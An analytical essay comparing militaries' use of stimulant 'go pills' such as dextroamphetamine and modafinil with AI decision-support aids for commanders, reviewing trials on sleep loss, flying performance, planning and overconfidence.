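# What military use of stimulant drugs suggests about AI aids for commanders

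## What are the drugs and the AI aids being compared?

Since the Second World War, armed forces have given healthy people stimulants, drugs that raise alertness, to keep them working when they have no chance to sleep. The practice continues under doctors' supervision, mostly among aircrew, who call the tablets "go pills". More recently, armed forces have begun to give commanders and their staffs AI decision-support systems, or AI aids. This software supplies information, predictions or recommendations, but a human still formally makes the decision. The drugs have some eighty years of use behind them, including trials, accidents and much argument. The question is how much of that record applies to AI aids, which have very little history of their own.

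### What sleep loss does

Two bodily processes govern how alert a person is at a given hour. Sleep pressure builds from waking, and only sleep, especially deep sleep, reduces it. The circadian rhythm, the body's daily clock, promotes activity by day and sleep by night, whatever the person is doing. Jensen, in *Fatigue Management Training for Maximum Endurance Flight in the Mobility Air Force*, puts the peak of alertness in the late afternoon and the trough in the hours before dawn. The two effects add up. A crew that wakes in the morning and takes off that night starts with a full day of sleep pressure and is still flying during the pre-dawn trough. Microsleeps, which are brief, involuntary lapses into light sleep, become more likely then.

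Lack of sleep most plainly impairs attention. The U.S. Air Force's *Flight and Operational Medicine Program (FOMP)* (2020), a manual for the service's medical staff, says that short sleep slows reactions, causes "cognitive distortions" and weakens vigilance, which is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Supervisors who take the Air Force's fatigue training see a demonstration of how the impairment compares with that from alcohol. Lack of sleep also impairs flying skill. In *Stimulant Use in Extended Flight Operations* (1997), Cornum, Caldwell and Cornum describe helicopter pilots who were given a placebo and flew a simulator from one in the morning until five in the afternoon after a night without sleep. The pilots had the most trouble between three and ten in the morning. They improved a little in the afternoon but did not regain their normal accuracy.

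Judgement is harder to measure. Jensen cites a study of three fatigue-related air crashes in which the captains briefed their crews inadequately, handled unexpected problems badly and failed to lead. Three crashes are too few to show how often fatigue has these effects, but commanders, like pilots, have to brief, lead and handle unexpected problems.

How much sleep loss impairs thinking depends on what other strains the person is under. *Human Performance Enhancement* (2018), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that cognitive performance fell by as much as 70 percent among sleep-deprived service members. Several of the experiments cited in that passage also involved heat, hunger, thirst or hard exercise, so the figure fits the worst field conditions better than one missed night. Milder sleep loss is common in the military. In a 2018 Pentagon survey, 64.3 percent of active-duty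 personnel slept less than seven hours a day, compared with nearly one in three American adults, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of Sleep and Fatigue in Military Aviation* (2025).

### How the drugs act

Amphetamine is a synthetic drug with a chemical structure close to that of adrenaline and noradrenaline. It makes nerve cells release more of their signalling chemicals, including dopamine, and keeps dopamine active for longer by blocking its reabsorption. Dopamine affects wakefulness, but it also acts on the brain's reward centres, which gives the drug much of its potential for abuse. Doctors in the 1930s were struck that amphetamine sharpened alertness with comparatively little effect on blood pressure or heart rate. They soon saw harmful effects too. Cornum and colleagues list insomnia, euphoria, paranoia and psychosis among the effects of long use at rising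 doses. Dextroamphetamine, sold as Dexedrine, is the more potent of the two mirror-image molecules in ordinary amphetamine and the form that American forces now issue.

The French company Lafon developed modafinil much later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998 for narcolepsy, an illness that makes people fall asleep during the day, and in 2003 for people whose shift work disrupts their sleep. Pharmacologists are less sure how it works. It too slows the reabsorption of dopamine, though more weakly than amphetamine does. US law treats modafinil as the less risky drug, placing it in Schedule IV and dextroamphetamine in Schedule II, the strictest class for drugs that doctors may prescribe. CNAS describes modafinil as not generally addictive, but the FDA warns that it may lead to abuse or dependence.

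Caffeine instead blocks the action of adenosine, a substance that builds up in the brain while a person is awake and produces part of the feeling of sleep pressure. Caffeine's effect peaks after about an hour, and some of it lasts for eight hours.

The prescription drugs stay in the body longer than caffeine. A person clears half a dose of caffeine in about five hours, but needs roughly ten to twelve hours for dextroamphetamine and twelve to fifteen for modafinil. A pill that a pilot takes at midnight can therefore still be active when the pilot wants to sleep the next morning. American forces also issue sedatives, or "no-go pills", to help crews sleep in poor quarters or at odd hours.

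These drugs hold off the effects of lost sleep for some hours, but the person still has to sleep afterwards. The usual aim is restoration, which means bringing a tired person back towards rested performance. Enhancement, which means raising a rested person above that level, is a more doubtful aim. The U.S. Air Force writes its rules mainly for restoration, but it leaves some room for enhancement, because commanders may also authorise go pills for missions that do not disrupt normal sleep if the pills would otherwise benefit the mission.

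### From Pervitin to modafinil

Militaries first issued stimulants on a mass scale in the Second World War. In 1940, German forces handed out millions of tablets of Pervitin, a brand of methamphetamine, which is a close relative of amphetamine. British forces used Benzedrine, a brand of amphetamine. Soldiers, sailors and aircrew took the drugs largely without medical oversight. A U.S. Navy guide for flight surgeons (the doctors who look after aircrew) cites British and German pilots as the precedent for the Navy's own use. Cornum and colleagues also list the Japanese as users and write that American troops reportedly had no access, but U.S. forces did issue Benzedrine in the later years of the war.

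The US Air Force formally approved stimulants only in 1960, for Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers. Tactical Air Command, which flew the fighters, followed in 1962 because it worried about pilots alone in the cockpit on long, dull crossings. One Air Force pilot told Cornum and colleagues that a whole flight of fighters bound for Germany had diverted to England because some of the pilots could not stay awake.

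Hardly any written records of stimulant use in Vietnam survive, so the account relies on pilots' memories. One pilot who flew Cobra helicopter gunships there at age twenty recalled that "uppers" were available like candy, with essentially no control over dose or frequency. Another took amphetamine in Vietnam and again as a squadron commander during the 1989 invasion of Panama. He remembered feeling nervous and "wired" in Vietnam but merely wide awake in Panama. Cornum and colleagues attributed the difference to the small, prescription-quality doses he took under medical control in Panama. That explanation is plausible, but one man's memories of two wars are not enough to confirm it.

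By the 1991 Gulf War the practice was routine. Among pilots who answered an anonymous questionnaire, 65 percent had used amphetamine during the deployment to the region and 57 percent had taken it at least once during the air war. In March 1991, just after the war, the Air Force's chief of staff ended the policy. Cornum and colleagues, two serving officers and a scientist, wanted the ban lifted. They could only guess at the reasons for it, and suggested fear of addiction, fear that commanders would use pills in place of rest, a feeling that chemical help is immoral, and the embarrassment of issuing amphetamines during a national campaign against drugs. The Air Force brought the pills back in 1996, but their paper, published in spring 1997, argued against the ban as if it were still in force.

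Modafinil then offered a way to keep crews awake with less risk of abuse. By 2018 the Air Force had authorised it for crews of bombers and multi-seat fighters. CNAS expected the Army and Navy to approve it soon, but they have been slow to do so.

### Which drugs forces permit now

In May 2025, the Congressional Research Service listed dextroamphetamine as authorised for aviators in all the US services and modafinil in the Air Force alone. It found no rule that covers the whole Department of Defense. Each service decides which aviators may take the drugs and when, and all of them treat proper rest and limits on duty hours as the first remedy for fatigue. By contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration does not permit commercial pilots to use stimulants.

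In October 2022 the U.S. Air Force amended its medical manual to set one policy on "fatigue countermeasure medications" for the regular force, the reserves, the Air National Guard and the Space Force. Writers on the subject often quote an older instruction, issued in 2012 for Air Force special operations, as the current rule. The 2022 policy is meant for missions of more than eight hours in helicopters and single-pilot aircraft, and more than twelve in aircraft with several crew members. The approved drugs are on a separate list, which the service's medical agency can revise without rewriting the manual. Jensen, writing after the 2022 amendment, names dextroamphetamine and modafinil as the two go pills available.

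Demand for these drugs may grow. American bombers flew nonstop for 37 hours to strike Iran in 2025, and Jensen expects a war in the Pacific to require transport and tanker crews to work duty periods of up to 48 hours, twice the present limit. The French and Indian air forces have also reported using modafinil.

All these permissions are for people who fly or who fight in special warfare units. They do not cover an officer on the night shift at a headquarters, who gets coffee instead.

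### What a commander, a staff and an AI aid do

Command is the authority to direct military forces, together with responsibility for the result. One person holds it, but above the level of a small unit that person needs a staff of officers to do the preparatory work. Intelligence officers assess the enemy using patrol reports, intercepted signals and imagery. Others keep track of friendly units, fuel, ammunition and casualties. When a task arrives, planners draft several possible plans, called courses of action, and test them against what the enemy might do. The commander decides which plan, if any, to use, and the staff turns the decision into orders. Targeting follows a shorter version of this cycle, repeated many times a day in a busy war. Analysts propose a target, planners match it with a weapon, a military lawyer advises, and an authorized officer approves or refuses the strike.

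Most of this work involves handling information, and there is usually more of it than the staff can read. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes commanders' interest in AI to that problem. The problem is worst at the operational level of war, which covers campaigns and lies between single battles and national strategy.

An AI aid can take over part of nearly every job in the headquarters. Some aids fuse sensor data, combining radar, imagery and intercepts into one picture and working out which reports concern the same vehicle. Others flag anomalies, such as a ship off its usual route or trucks at a site that was empty the day before. Newer ones include a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, so a staff officer can ask a question in ordinary English or request a draft plan.

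Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give an example in which analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in an area. The system combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles and local people's social media posts about unusual movements. It produces a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst picks one target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. When new intelligence arrives that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already on the spot. The new plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius, which changes the estimate of civilian harm. The commander, with a military lawyer, must then weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance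 that the target escapes.

The example is an illustration, but armed forces already use such systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the United States has used them in operations in Iran and that states are increasingly using them in Gaza and Ukraine. They also note that the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System reportedly incorporated Anthropic's language model Claude.

Some outputs on such a screen deserve more trust than others. CSET separates predictions that rest on physical laws, such as a blast radius, from predictions about people, such as what the enemy will do next. For predictions about people, good models do not exist, data from real combat are scarce, and no amount of computing removes the uncertainty.

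Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action, whereas an AI aid produces a recommendation that a person must act on. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, makes the same distinction. According to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, it covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They regard this exclusion as a gap. The software has already selected and ordered the options before an officer sees them, so the officer's approval may involve less judgement than the policy relies on. How much less depends on what the officer does between reading the list and signing, which the software's legal category does not determine.

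### Why compare them

The U.S. Air Force groups drugs and AI together as forms of human performance enhancement. The part of its manual on special warfare troops describes a spectrum from means inside the body, such as drugs, to means outside it, such as software and artificial intelligence. The list also includes body armour, so the grouping alone does little to show that drugs and AI are comparable.

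People also turn to both go pills and AI aids when they must decide well with too little sleep, too little time or too much information. A senior commander authorises the pills for a mission, and a headquarters acquires the software and gives it to its officers, so the users did not choose to introduce either one and may find it awkward to refuse. Formal responsibility stays with the user in both cases. A pilot who has taken a pill still commands the aircraft, and an officer who has read the software's ranked list still approves the strike.

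## How much do stimulants improve military performance?

Small trials show fairly consistently that stimulants and modafinil keep people's attention and flying closer to their rested standard through a night without sleep. The drugs' benefit to planning and judgement, which are most of a commander's job, is much less certain, and some experiments suggest there is none.

### Flying after a night without sleep

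Ehlert and Wilson (2021), in *Stimulant Use as a Fatigue Countermeasure in Aviation*, searched for every experiment that tested pilots in a simulator or an aircraft after giving them caffeine, dextroamphetamine or modafinil. They found twelve, with 6 to 32 pilots in each and 164 in total. Half of the experiments came from a single series by John Caldwell and his colleagues at the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory in Alabama.

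Caldwell's dextroamphetamine trials all followed nearly the same plan. Helicopter pilots trained on Monday, flew rested on Tuesday, and then stayed awake through the night and all of Wednesday. They took 10 mg of dextroamphetamine or a placebo at midnight, 4 a.m. and 8 a.m., and flew at 1, 5 and 9 a.m. and at 1 and 5 p.m. After a night's sleep, they repeated the two days with the other pill. Neither the pilots nor the experimenters knew which pill was which. A computer recorded how far each pilot strayed from the assigned heading, altitude and airspeed during standard manoeuvres.

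The table lists the nine trials in the review that scored the flying of sleep-deprived pilots.

| Pilots and setting | Hours awake | Drug and dose | Result against placebo or no drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 men, helicopter simulator | 37 | Dextroamphetamine, 3 × 10 mg | Better on 4 of 6 manoeuvres |
| 10 men, real helicopter | 37 | Dextroamphetamine, 3 × 10 mg | Better on 5 of 6 |
| 6 women, helicopter simulator | 37 | Dextroamphetamine, 3 × 10 mg | Better on 4 of 6 |
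| 5 men and 1 woman, helicopter simulator | 64 | Dextroamphetamine, 3 × 10 mg on each of two days | Better on 6 of 6 |
| 6 men, helicopter simulator | 40 | Modafinil, 3 × 200 mg | Better on 1 of 6 overall, on others at some hours |
| 10 men, F-117 jet simulator | 37 | Modafinil, 3 × 100 mg | Better on 5 manoeuvres from a different set |
| 17 men and 1 woman, mostly real helicopter | 40 | Modafinil, 3 × 100 mg, or dextroamphetamine, 3 × 5 mg | No significant difference |
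| 30 men and 2 women, helicopter simulator | 68 | Caffeine, 3 × 200 mg; modafinil, 3 × 100 mg; or dextroamphetamine, 3 × 5 mg | Dextroamphetamine better on climbs only |
| 13 student pilots, jet simulator | 30 | Caffeine, 4 × 200 mg | No significant difference |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why four dextroamphetamine trials in a row all favoured the drug, although it would produce an occasional significant result across so many manoeuvres and times of day. The advantage also tended to appear at five and nine in the morning, when pilots on placebo flew worst. In all four trials, recordings of brain activity showed less of one kind of slow wave, which increases with lack of sleep, when the pilots had taken dextroamphetamine.

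The F-117 trial gives the clearest idea of how large the effect is. The pilots' accuracy stayed within roughly 15 to 30 percent of its rested level on modafinil, but fell by as much as 60 to 100 percent without it. This is a large effect, but the trial's design was weaker than that of the helicopter trials because the researchers did not randomise the order of treatments, and only the pilots were unaware of what they had taken. Modafinil also has a narrower range of comfortable doses than the table suggests. Helicopter pilots who took 200 mg three times reported nausea, vertigo and jitteriness, whereas the F-117 pilots, who took half as much, had very few side effects.

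Simulator trials probably overstate how much the drugs help. Caldwell reported a trial in a real helicopter in *The Efficacy of Dextroamphetamine for Sustaining Helicopter Pilot Performance*, and noted that such studies were "virtually nonexistent". He and a colleague later compared its results with those of the matching simulator trial. The drug's effect was larger in the simulator on five of the six manoeuvres, and they judged its effect in real flight to be modest at best. (The drug looks better in the real helicopter in the table because the table counts significant results, which depend on the number of pilots as well as the size of the effect.) Flying a real aircraft may itself wake a tired pilot up, leaving less room for the drug to help, and turbulence makes everyone's flying more erratic. Combat would presumably be more arousing still. The test flights also lasted an hour or less,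 while the missions for which air forces allow the pills usually last more than eight hours.

Studies of caffeine in pilots had mixed results. The Finnish student pilots in the last row of the table flew no better with it, but each group had only six or seven pilots, too few to detect anything but a large effect. Thirty civilian pilots who were not deprived of sleep for the experiment also showed no overall benefit, though those who had slept least the night before seemed to benefit somewhat. In a third study, U.S. Air Force pilots ate caffeinated pudding during long simulated night flights in the U-2 spy plane. Their scores on tests of tracking and memory held up for most of the night, while the scores of pilots on placebo fell quickly.

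### One missed night

Staying awake for 37 hours or more is unusual even in the military. More often, an officer or pilot works a normal day and must then carry on until morning. Two recent European trials tested this situation.

Both used the psychomotor vigilance task, the standard laboratory measure of sleepiness. For ten minutes, a person watches for a signal that appears at irregular intervals of a few seconds and presses a button as fast as possible each time. A response slower than half a second counts as a lapse. The task requires almost no thought, so it is very sensitive to sleep loss but measures little else.

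Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, tested 32 members of the Dutch air force, 21 of them pilots. Each person took 200 mg of modafinil, 300 mg of caffeine and a placebo on separate nights, except for two who missed the caffeine night. They took each dose just after midnight, when they had been awake for about 17 hours. From two until eight in the morning, participants reacted faster and had fewer lapses on either drug than on placebo. In a harder task, they steered a dot with a joystick while watching for a hexagon. The benefits on this task did not appear until four or six in the morning, and neither drug significantly reduced the average steering error over the whole night.

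Modafinil did better than caffeine only towards the end of the night, with faster reactions from 6 a.m. and fewer lapses in attention at 8 a.m. For most of a night shift, 300 mg of caffeine, or roughly three cups of coffee, did about as much for vigilance as the prescription drug.

In 57 percent of cases, participants correctly guessed which capsule they had taken. The researchers concluded that the blinding had held, but random guessing among three options would be right only a third of the time. Expectation may therefore account for some of the effect.

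*Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025) reports larger differences in a smaller group. Because of Covid restrictions, eleven Belgian military student pilots stayed up all night at home and tested themselves online. They took 200 mg of modafinil at 8 pm and again at 4 am on one night, and a placebo on the other. When rested, their reaction times on the vigilance task averaged 322 milliseconds before the modafinil night and 326 before the placebo night. At 4 am, they averaged 333 milliseconds and 3 lapses with modafinil, and 383 milliseconds and 12 lapses with the placebo. Modafinil largely restored rested performance, with no sign of enhancement. The students felt sleepier at noon and 4 pm the next day after modafinil than after the placebo. All eleven also knew which night they had taken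 modafinil, so expectation could have affected the results more than in the Dutch trial.

Modafinil sped up some students' reactions a great deal and others' hardly at all. Van Cutsem and colleagues subtracted each student's reaction time on modafinil from their reaction time on placebo at each hour. The variance in this gain was 1,720 between students and 189 within the same student from hour to hour, so differences between students made up 1,720 / (1,720 + 189), or 90 percent, of the total. Such differences made up only 19 percent of the variance in how much modafinil reduced the sleepiness students felt. Feeling more awake is therefore a poor guide to who is reacting faster.

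Each student had only one modafinil night and one placebo night, so "stable" here means only that the gain was steady across the hours of a single comparison. A student who had a bad placebo night would look like someone who responds well to modafinil. The researchers suggest that later trials repeat both conditions. They also looked at a gene that affects how the brain breaks down dopamine, but in only four students, and the pattern was the opposite of earlier findings. They advise testing each pilot on the ground before relying on the drug. The US Navy and the Dutch air force already require a trial dose on the ground, though mainly to catch side effects, so a pilot whom modafinil barely helps could still pass.

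Stimulants also restore less performance as sleep debt grows. *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning* reports gains from caffeine in people who worked through several nights with only short afternoon sleeps, but it also cites an experiment in which 300 mg every six hours did not keep people's thinking at its normal level through a second night awake. Repeated doses of modafinil likewise did not prevent decline over long periods without sleep, according to a review cited in *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*.

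### Judgement and planning

Fatigue impairs crews' decisions as well as their vigilance. Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues (2021), in *Fatigue in Aviation*, describe an American accident study in which crews whose captains had been awake for nearly 14 hours made 40 percent more errors than crews whose captains had been awake for about five. Most were failures to do something the crew should have done, and a drug that restores vigilance might prevent some of those. But the crews with the longer-awake captains also made more errors in tactical decisions. Fatigue also reduces the ability to change approach when the situation changes. Trials that score manoeuvres and reaction times cannot show whether a drug restores tactical decision-making or the ability to adapt.

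*Gambling when sleep deprived* (2012) reports an experiment that tested both vigilance and decisions in 54 healthy volunteers. They played the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game in which some decks pay well at first but lose money over time. Rested players learn to avoid those decks, but the volunteers chose badly after 23 hours awake. They played again after 46 hours, two hours after each had taken 600 mg of caffeine, 20 mg of dextroamphetamine, 400 mg of modafinil or a placebo, and still chose badly. All three drugs made people feel less sleepy and react better on the vigilance task. None of them improved play on the card game, but a night's sleep did.

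The experiment had 54 people in four groups, so it could have missed a small benefit, and a card game is very different from a military decision. The volunteers were also more tired than most officers would be. Still, the doses were high, and the vigilance results show that the drugs were working. Colleagues would normally judge whether an officer is fit to carry on by how alert the officer looks and how quickly he or she answers. An officer who has taken a pill may seem fit by both signs and still weigh risks like someone who has missed two nights' sleep.

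### Rested people

Stimulants have a weaker record of enhancing performance than of restoring it. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*, a review that uses chess as its example, finds that so-called smart drugs have no general effect, though each one helps with some tasks at some doses. *The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that the consistent benefits of amphetamine and methylphenidate, a stimulant that doctors prescribe for attention deficit disorder, include better memory of learned material after a delay. That might be more useful to a student revising for an exam than to a commander. In *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot study in healthy men, modafinil had no significant effect on any test, while caffeine improved sustained attention.

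Some results are more encouraging. In *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, volunteers needed fewer attempts to solve spatial planning puzzles after taking modafinil than after placebo, especially the hardest puzzles, and made fewer errors in a difficult memory search. Shao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Caffeine and modafinil counteract sleep deprivation through distinct neurocognitive pathways*, reported that fourteen young men were more accurate on a memory task after 36 hours awake on modafinil than they had been when rested. This does not establish that modafinil raised their performance above its rested level, because the study had no placebo group to separate the drug's effect from those of practice and time of day. The men had already practised the task by the later test, which took place at eight in the evening, when the body clock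 favours alertness, whereas the rested test took place at eight in the morning.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a task closer to real planning. In sessions at least a week apart, they gave forty people aged 18 to 35 a single dose of 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 30 mg of methylphenidate, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Participants then chose which items to put in a knapsack, trying to get the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item had its own weight and value. The number of possible combinations grows so fast as items are added that nobody can check them all, and picking the items with the best ratio of value to weight often gives the wrong answer. A planner dividing a limited number of aircraft among targets of unequal importance faces much the same problem.

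People solved about half the problems, and the drugs did not significantly change that. But on dextroamphetamine, they moved items in and out of the knapsack about seven more times per attempt than on placebo. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. Modafinil raised effort by a smaller amount, which was not statistically significant. On all three drugs, each move added less value, and the average drop was as large as if the problems had become 1.5 points harder on a 0-to-4 scale. The total value people packed also fell by a small but statistically significant amount.

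The explanation seems to lie in how people began. The first set of items that fills the knapsack usually shapes the rest of an attempt, and on the drugs that set had fewer items in common with the best solution. Participants then rearranged it more, but less systematically. Those who got above-average value from each move on placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and those who had been below average tended to rise above it. That reversal depends on a statistical model fitted to forty people, and another research group should try to repeat it before anyone bases policy on it. If it holds, the drugs would do the most harm to the planners a commander relies on most.

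The better scores on brief planning puzzles are weak evidence that stimulants help with long, complicated problems. Bowman and colleagues also gave their participants a battery of short tests, including a similar planning puzzle and a memory search. Neither a person's scores on those tests nor the drugs' effect on those scores predicted how the drugs changed that person's knapsack results. The participants had not spent the night awake, so the results bear on enhancement. Stimulants might still help a tired planner who would otherwise fall asleep.

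### What pilots reported from combat

In the Gulf War questionnaire, 65 percent of surveyed pilots reported using amphetamine, and most of those users thought it helped. *The use of amphetamines in U.S. Air Force tactical operations* (1995) reports in its abstract that 58 to 61 percent of users considered it beneficial or essential. Ehlert and Wilson quote much higher figures from the same survey, with 61 percent calling it essential and another 35 percent beneficial. The abstract's figures are safer to use. The abstract also gives the dose as 5 mg every four hours, which is half of what Caldwell's pilots took. The two trials in the table that used 5 mg doses found little or no improvement in flying.

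*Dextroamphetamine use during B-2 combat missions* (2004) covers 75 bomber pilots and 94 sorties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Flights from one airfield averaged 16.9 hours and flights from the other 35.3. Pilots used dextroamphetamine on 97 percent of the shorter sorties and 58 percent of the longer ones. Naps explain much of the difference. Pilots slept in the aircraft on 94 percent of the longer sorties but only 13 percent of the shorter ones, which often left no time for sleep. Of the pilots who took the drug, 97 percent noticed a benefit.

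Dutch fighter pilots in the Middle East rated modafinil similarly, reporting positive effects on 182 of 192 flights, or 95 percent (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2022, *Subjective Effects of Modafinil in Military Fighter Pilots During Deployment*).

Such surveys show that crews tolerate the drugs and want them, but not that the drugs work, because a pilot who took a pill does not know how the same flight would have gone without it. Tiredness comes and goes with the body clock, so a pilot who takes a tablet at four in the morning will probably feel better by nine even if the tablet does nothing. People also tend to feel the effect they expect. The pilots chose when to take the drug, and those who had liked it before were presumably more willing to take it again. On two thirds of the Dutch flights, they took it before they felt tired, so they had no fatigue at that point to compare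 with how they felt afterwards. Pilots may also be wrong about how well they flew. Comparing pilots who took the drug with similar pilots who did not would deal with some of these problems, and assigning the drug at random would deal with most.

*Vigilance Aid Use and Aircraft Carrier Landing Performance in Pilots* (Schallhorn, 2020) measured performance using the grades, from 0 to 5, that trained observers give every landing on a US aircraft carrier. The study covered 1,154 landings by 79 pilots returning from combat sorties against Islamic State that averaged about seven hours. Pilots had taken modafinil before a third of these landings. The average grade was 3.87 with the drug and 3.86 without.

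Schallhorn reads this as support for modafinil, because pilots tired enough to need it landed as well as the others. That may be right, but nobody recorded how tired each pilot was, and the figures would be the same if landing is a short, intensely concentrated task that fatigue hardly affects and the drug made no difference to it. The most senior pilots did land better with modafinil, by 0.19 of a grade, but that result comes from 108 landings in one of several subgroups. By comparison, pilots of newer aircraft, which have software to assist the landing, scored 0.25 of a grade higher than pilots of the older model.

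### Decisions in command

These trials and surveys measured performance in manoeuvres, puzzles and landings, as well as reaction times and opinions. None measured the quality of a commander's decisions, with or without a drug. One of the twelve studies in Ehlert and Wilson's review came closest by looking at how two-man helicopter crews worked together, but that is still very different from a staff preparing courses of action.

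Military laboratories had reason to test flying, because the services authorise the pills for aircrew. Planning is also harder to measure than flying. A computer can record how far a helicopter drifts from its altitude, but experienced officers will disagree about whether a plan was good, and a bad plan can succeed through luck. A trial of planning would need teams that work through the night on the same problem, random allocation to a drug, caffeine or placebo, and judges who grade the plans without knowing who took what. Van Cutsem and colleagues do call for research with war games, but they want it to test whether modafinil makes people dangerously overconfident.

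## Do stimulants make people overrate their own performance?

Modafinil probably makes some tired people overconfident, mainly in the first hours after a large dose. In the one experiment that compared it directly with dextroamphetamine, people on dextroamphetamine judged their own performance accurately. The studies are few and mostly small, and they measure confidence in ways that are hard to compare.

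### Measuring overconfidence

The usual method is to ask for a number. A volunteer decides, for example, which of two lines is longer, and then states the probability that the answer is right. With two options, 50 percent means a guess. After many such questions, the researcher subtracts the percentage of correct answers from the average stated confidence:

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − percentage of answers correct

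Someone who is 80 percent confident on average and gets 70 percent right scores +10 points. A negative score means underconfidence. A score near zero means good calibration, and people who are bad at the task can still get one if their confidence is also low.

A drug can change confidence, accuracy or both, as these invented figures show.

| Case | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
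|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 80% | 70% | +10 |
| Drug raises confidence only | 85% | 70% | +15 |
| Drug raises accuracy more than confidence | 85% | 80% | +5 |
| Drug raises confidence more than accuracy | 90% | 75% | +15 |

Higher confidence on a drug is therefore not an error in itself. A person who goes from 80 to 85 percent confident while accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent has become better calibrated. A person can also perform better but overrate that performance by more, as in the last row.

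The score doesn't measure whether people can tell their better answers from their worse ones. A person who states 70 percent confidence in every answer and gets 70 percent right scores zero but cannot tell which answers need checking. *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term "resolution" for this ability. It also distinguishes confidence in single answers from a verdict on how the whole task went. Verdicts on the whole task depend more on what people believe about themselves and tend to be more overconfident.

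### Sixty-four hours without sleep

The main evidence comes from Canada's defence research laboratory. In *Self-monitoring cognitive performance during sleep-deprivation*, Baranski and Pigeau (1997) kept people awake and doing mental work for 64 hours. They gave participants 300 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of dextroamphetamine or a placebo, and tested them on visual judgement and complex mental addition.

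People on placebo did worse as the hours passed, and worst at the low points of the body clock, but they remained good judges of their own performance. People on dextroamphetamine also judged their own performance well throughout the 64 hours. People on modafinil reliably overestimated theirs, most of all between two and four hours after a dose. Baranski and Pigeau accepted that modafinil was safe and effective against fatigue, but they wanted to better understand how its effects on feelings and performance are related before anyone recommended it.

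An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (Pigeau, Naitoh and colleagues, 1995), describes a trial of the same drugs at the same doses in 41 military volunteers. The volunteers took them at 11.30 p.m. on the first night, 5.30 a.m. on the second and 3.30 p.m. on the third day. Both drugs improved performance compared with placebo. The match in drugs, doses and hours suggests that the two papers describe one trial. If so, each group had about fourteen people, and the overconfident group was also performing better than the placebo group. Its error would be the one in the last row of the table.

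With fourteen people per group, the study could detect a large effect but not estimate its size well, and it could have missed a moderate effect of dextroamphetamine. A low dose does not explain the lack of observed overconfidence on dextroamphetamine, because the 20 mg given was twice what Caldwell's helicopter pilots took at a time.

### Rested volunteers

Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance*, then tested whether modafinil had the same effect on people who had slept. They gave 18 healthy adults modafinil at 4 mg per kilogram (about 300 mg) and compared it with a placebo. The volunteers took tests before the dose and again 90 and 180 minutes after it, so the last session fell within the period when the sleep-deprived group had been most overconfident.

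In a study by Baranski and colleagues, modafinil reduced fatigue and improved motivation, reaction time and vigilance. Volunteers' confidence in each answer was well calibrated on both modafinil and placebo. When they judged their performance on a whole task, they showed a tendency towards overconfidence on modafinil, but it was not statistically significant.

The dose was about the same as in the 64-hour experiment, so a large dose does not seem to be enough by itself to produce marked overconfidence. Lack of sleep may be necessary too. With only 18 people, however, a real but smaller effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Neither experiment can show whether the smaller doses that air forces generally use would be safer, because each tested only one dose.

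Amphetamine can also make rested people overestimate how much it has helped them. *Objective and subjective cognitive enhancing effects of mixed amphetamine salts in healthy people* (Ilieva, Boland and Farah, 2013) tested 46 young adults on a mixture of amphetamine salts and on a placebo. The drug did not generally improve their test performance, but participants believed it had helped them more than the placebo had.

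That seems to conflict with the good self-monitoring on dextroamphetamine in the Canadian trial. One difference is that Ilieva and her colleagues tested rested people, whom amphetamine helps less. Another is that they asked people to judge the pill's effect, and someone who can feel a stimulant working may assume that it helps with everything. A person can make that mistake and still know which individual sums were hard. Baranski and colleagues' rested volunteers showed a hint of the same pattern on modafinil. Their confidence in single answers was well calibrated, but they had a slight tendency to overrate their overall performance.

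### What tiredness does to confidence

The evidence on sleep loss without drugs is mixed, but most of it does not support the idea that people on modafinil are overconfident simply because they are tired. *Effects of sleep loss on confidence-accuracy relationships for reasoning and eyewitness memory* (Blagrove and Akehurst, 2000) compared 48 people who had been awake for 29 to 50 hours with 45 controls. The tired group underestimated its performance on tests of logical reasoning and on Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles. Blagrove and Akehurst suggested that this caution might offset some of the practical harm of sleep loss.

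Sundelin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 91 people who stayed up all night and 91 who slept. The next day, everyone took five short tests three times and rated each result from 1 to 9. The sleepless group rated itself lower, with 51 percent of its ratings at or above the overall median, against 68 percent in the rested group. Since the sleepless group also tended to perform worse, its lower ratings were right on average.

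People in both groups judged their own performance poorly. Sundelin and colleagues checked whether people who scored above the median also rated themselves above it, and whether low scorers rated themselves below it. The sleep-deprived participants were right 55 percent of the time and the rested ones 59 percent, while chance would give 50. They put the probability that sleep loss makes a difference of ten points or more at under 1 percent. But as they acknowledge, accuracy this close to chance has little room to fall. A test on which rested people judge themselves better might therefore reveal more harm.

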